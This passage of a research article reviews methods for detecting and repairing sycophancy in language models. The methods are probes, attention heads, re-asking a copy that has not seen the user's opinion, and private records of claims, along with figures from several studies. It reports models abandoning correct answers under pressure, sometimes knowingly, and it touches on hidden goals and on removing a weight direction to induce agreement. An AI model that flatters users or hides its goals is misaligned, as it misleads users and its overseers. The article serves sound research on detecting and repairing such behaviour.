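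Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, without such an example, the model may not have believed it had the goal. If so, the probe missed these denials because the model held no contrary belief, just as a truth detector would miss an answer when the model doesn't retrieve the truth. But the added example also put evidence of the goal into the text, and the probes had been trained on conversations that contained such evidence. The AUROC rose in all eight versions, so evidence that was easier to detect may explain part of the improvement.

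Some of this detection may not require activations. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as the axial probe on the hidden goals (a median AUROC of 0.91 for both). This comparison needs only token probabilities, which some commercial services provide. However, a self-deceived model might sincerely favour "Yes", and the check would then fail.

### Reading the pressure signal

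If a user's stated opinion has redirected retrieval, the activations should still show it. The early attention heads that Chen and colleagues found are a natural place to look, because they encode the user's preferred option rather than the correct one. Researchers could train a probe to read that option from these heads' outputs and flag the model's answer when it matches.

This would find every kind of agreement, including agreement with users who are right. Suppose users state an opinion in 2,000 of the 10,000 conversations, and the model gives the user's answer in 1,500 of them: the 500 sycophantic answers and 1,000 where the user is correct. A perfect detector of followed opinions would flag all 1,500, but only a third of the flagged answers would be sycophantic. A program that reads the conversation could often do the same without access to activations. The heads might be more useful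 when a user hints at an answer indirectly, since they also respond to descriptions that share no words with the option.

Bare pushback needs its own detector because it works through largely different heads and contains no preferred option for the probe to read. Larger models may also need different detectors, since Chen and colleagues studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Mirtaheri and Belkin train their probes to detect whether a hint changed the model's answer, so the probes don't flag every answer that agrees with the hint. Once trained, the probes need only the activations from the run with the hint, and they can work whether or not the model has retained the truth.

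These probes are only modestly accurate, though, with a best published AUROC of 0.82 before the reasoning. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that AUROC catches about 36% of the changed answers at a 5% false-alarm rate. The truth detector in the worked example catches 43% when half the cases leave no truth signal. The probe might do better than the truth detector if most cases left no truth signal. The probe also flags useful corrections.

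### Asking a copy that hasn't seen the opinion

The most direct way to find out whether a remark changed an answer is to ask again without it:

1. Copy the conversation into a new session and delete the user's opinion, along with any earlier replies that depended on it.
2. Ask for the answer several times.
3. Flag the original answer if it differs from the one the model usually gives in the new session.

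Smith and colleagues point out that sycophancy can be measured from behaviour alone, unlike strategic deception by a model that might recognise the test and adapt to it.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) let a model consult a copy of itself whose prompt doesn't show which side of a dispute is the user's. They call this method self-blinding and tested it on 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about cleaning. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" showed which was the user's. Swapping these labels changed the relative logits for the two sides by an average of 16.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. The blinded copy's prompt instead used labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

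Telling a model to disregard the information is a poor substitute for removing it. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. In a separate test on decisions such as loan approvals, they asked it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender. The average gap between its answers and those of a copy that didn't have this information grew from 3.85 to 9.24 logits.

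The researchers also showed the models the blinded copy's verdicts before the models decided the disputes. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they overruled an unbiased judgment they had seen. But motivated bias could produce the same difference. The parents might trust an independent investigator who cleared their son and find fault with one who didn't, without ever accepting that the second was right.

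In the worked example, suppose the company asks again in the 1,500 conversations where the model gave the user's answer. The new answer differs in 475 of the 500 sycophantic cases, and in 150 cases where the user had corrected a mistake by the model. So 76% of the 625 flagged cases are sycophantic, and this figure doesn't depend on whether the model retained the truth. But the company has to generate at least 1,500 extra answers, and someone still has to separate the useful corrections from the harmful changes.

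Deleting the opinion can also be difficult because, in a long conversation, it may be mixed with facts that the copy needs. In the disputes, the models rarely consulted a copy on their own, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

### Recording claims before the challenge

When a user objects to finished work, a record the model made beforehand can replace the blinded copy. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five of Google's Gemini models keep a private list of their main claims, with the evidence for each claim and their confidence in it from 0 to 1, before they saw the user's reply.

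The model then had to follow a revision rule. If its confidence in a claim was at least 0.5, it should respond to a vague complaint by keeping the work and asking which case had failed. It should respond to a specific complaint by checking the claim and changing it only if it found an error. If its confidence was lower, it should fix a specific fault or ask about a vague one.

In one experiment, the models judged whether computer code met a list of requirements, and a user then complained without naming a fault. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments (744 of 6,074) without the method and only one of 6,130 with it. The complaint had lowered their confidence by about as much when the code was right as when it was wrong, so they weren't using the complaint to detect errors.

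Another experiment, in which users criticised finished reports and calculations, tested whether the timing of the record mattered.

| Method | Good drafts spoiled after a mistaken complaint | Flawed drafts fixed after a valid one |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Record written before the complaint | 12.0% | 92% |

The difference in the last column is a single draft out of 25. The difference in the middle column is much larger and bears on whether the models were lying. If they had kept their original judgment and merely told the user what he wanted to hear, a private record written after the complaint should have worked nearly as well as one written before. It didn't, so the complaint seems to have changed the judgment, as it would in self-deception or ordinary updating. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may write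 a private record to match the reply it is about to give.

Bui also tried giving the models their earlier records without the revision rule, but the models still tended to treat an objection as an order to change the answer. Some of their yielding may therefore be obedience, which doesn't require a change of belief.

A company could also use the record as a detector, flagging any reply that abandons a high-confidence claim without a new check or new evidence. It would need only the ability to add instructions and read the private notes. The method can't help if the question already includes an opinion, as in "I'm fairly sure it's Venus", because the model has no chance to record a view beforehand. It can also make a model stick to an early mistake, which happened when smaller models reviewed financial calculations. Models also sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into a later record as if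 it were an established fact.

### Repairing each pattern

The right repair also depends on the pattern. In the invented planet example, doubling the truth signal would raise Mercury's probability from 25% to 97% if the truth were a competitor, but lower it from 1% to 0.03% if the truth were a guide. If the model hadn't retrieved the truth, there would be no signal to double.

Some models have a signal that may be worth strengthening to reduce sycophancy. When Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from Gemma-2-27B, the share of false claims the model agreed with rose from 10.5% to 100%. This suggests that the model's resistance depends heavily on that direction. Strengthening it might not prevent the remaining sycophantic answers, though, because they may have a different cause. Anyone with access to the weights could also remove the direction to make the model agree with false claims.

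Weakening the opinion's influence should help under all three patterns, as long as it happens early enough. Disabling a few of the heads that Chen and colleagues identified weakened this influence in Llama and slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions. Another option is to steer the heads that predict giving in after a challenge, but *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports only the effect on the models' answers and leaves wider effects on their behaviour for later work.

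Both repairs can make a model worse at accepting corrections, though in different cases. A truth signal contains only what the model takes to be true, so strengthening it would make the model's confident mistakes harder to correct. It should do less harm where the model has no answer of its own, because there is little to strengthen. Weakening the influence of the user's opinion would also affect those cases, where the model has the most to learn from a user who knows the answer. Shapira and colleagues found that this kind of loss extends to credible sources.

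Anyone testing a repair should therefore give the model valid corrections as well as mistaken ones. Bui did this with hints on difficult academic questions. Each model's score was the average of the share of mistaken hints it resisted and the share of valid hints it accepted, so a model that ignored every hint would score 50%. Prompts that told the models to be stubborn made them resist more mistaken hints but also reject more valid ones. Recording claims first raised the score by 6 to 7 percentage points in all four models tested, to between 63% and 79%.
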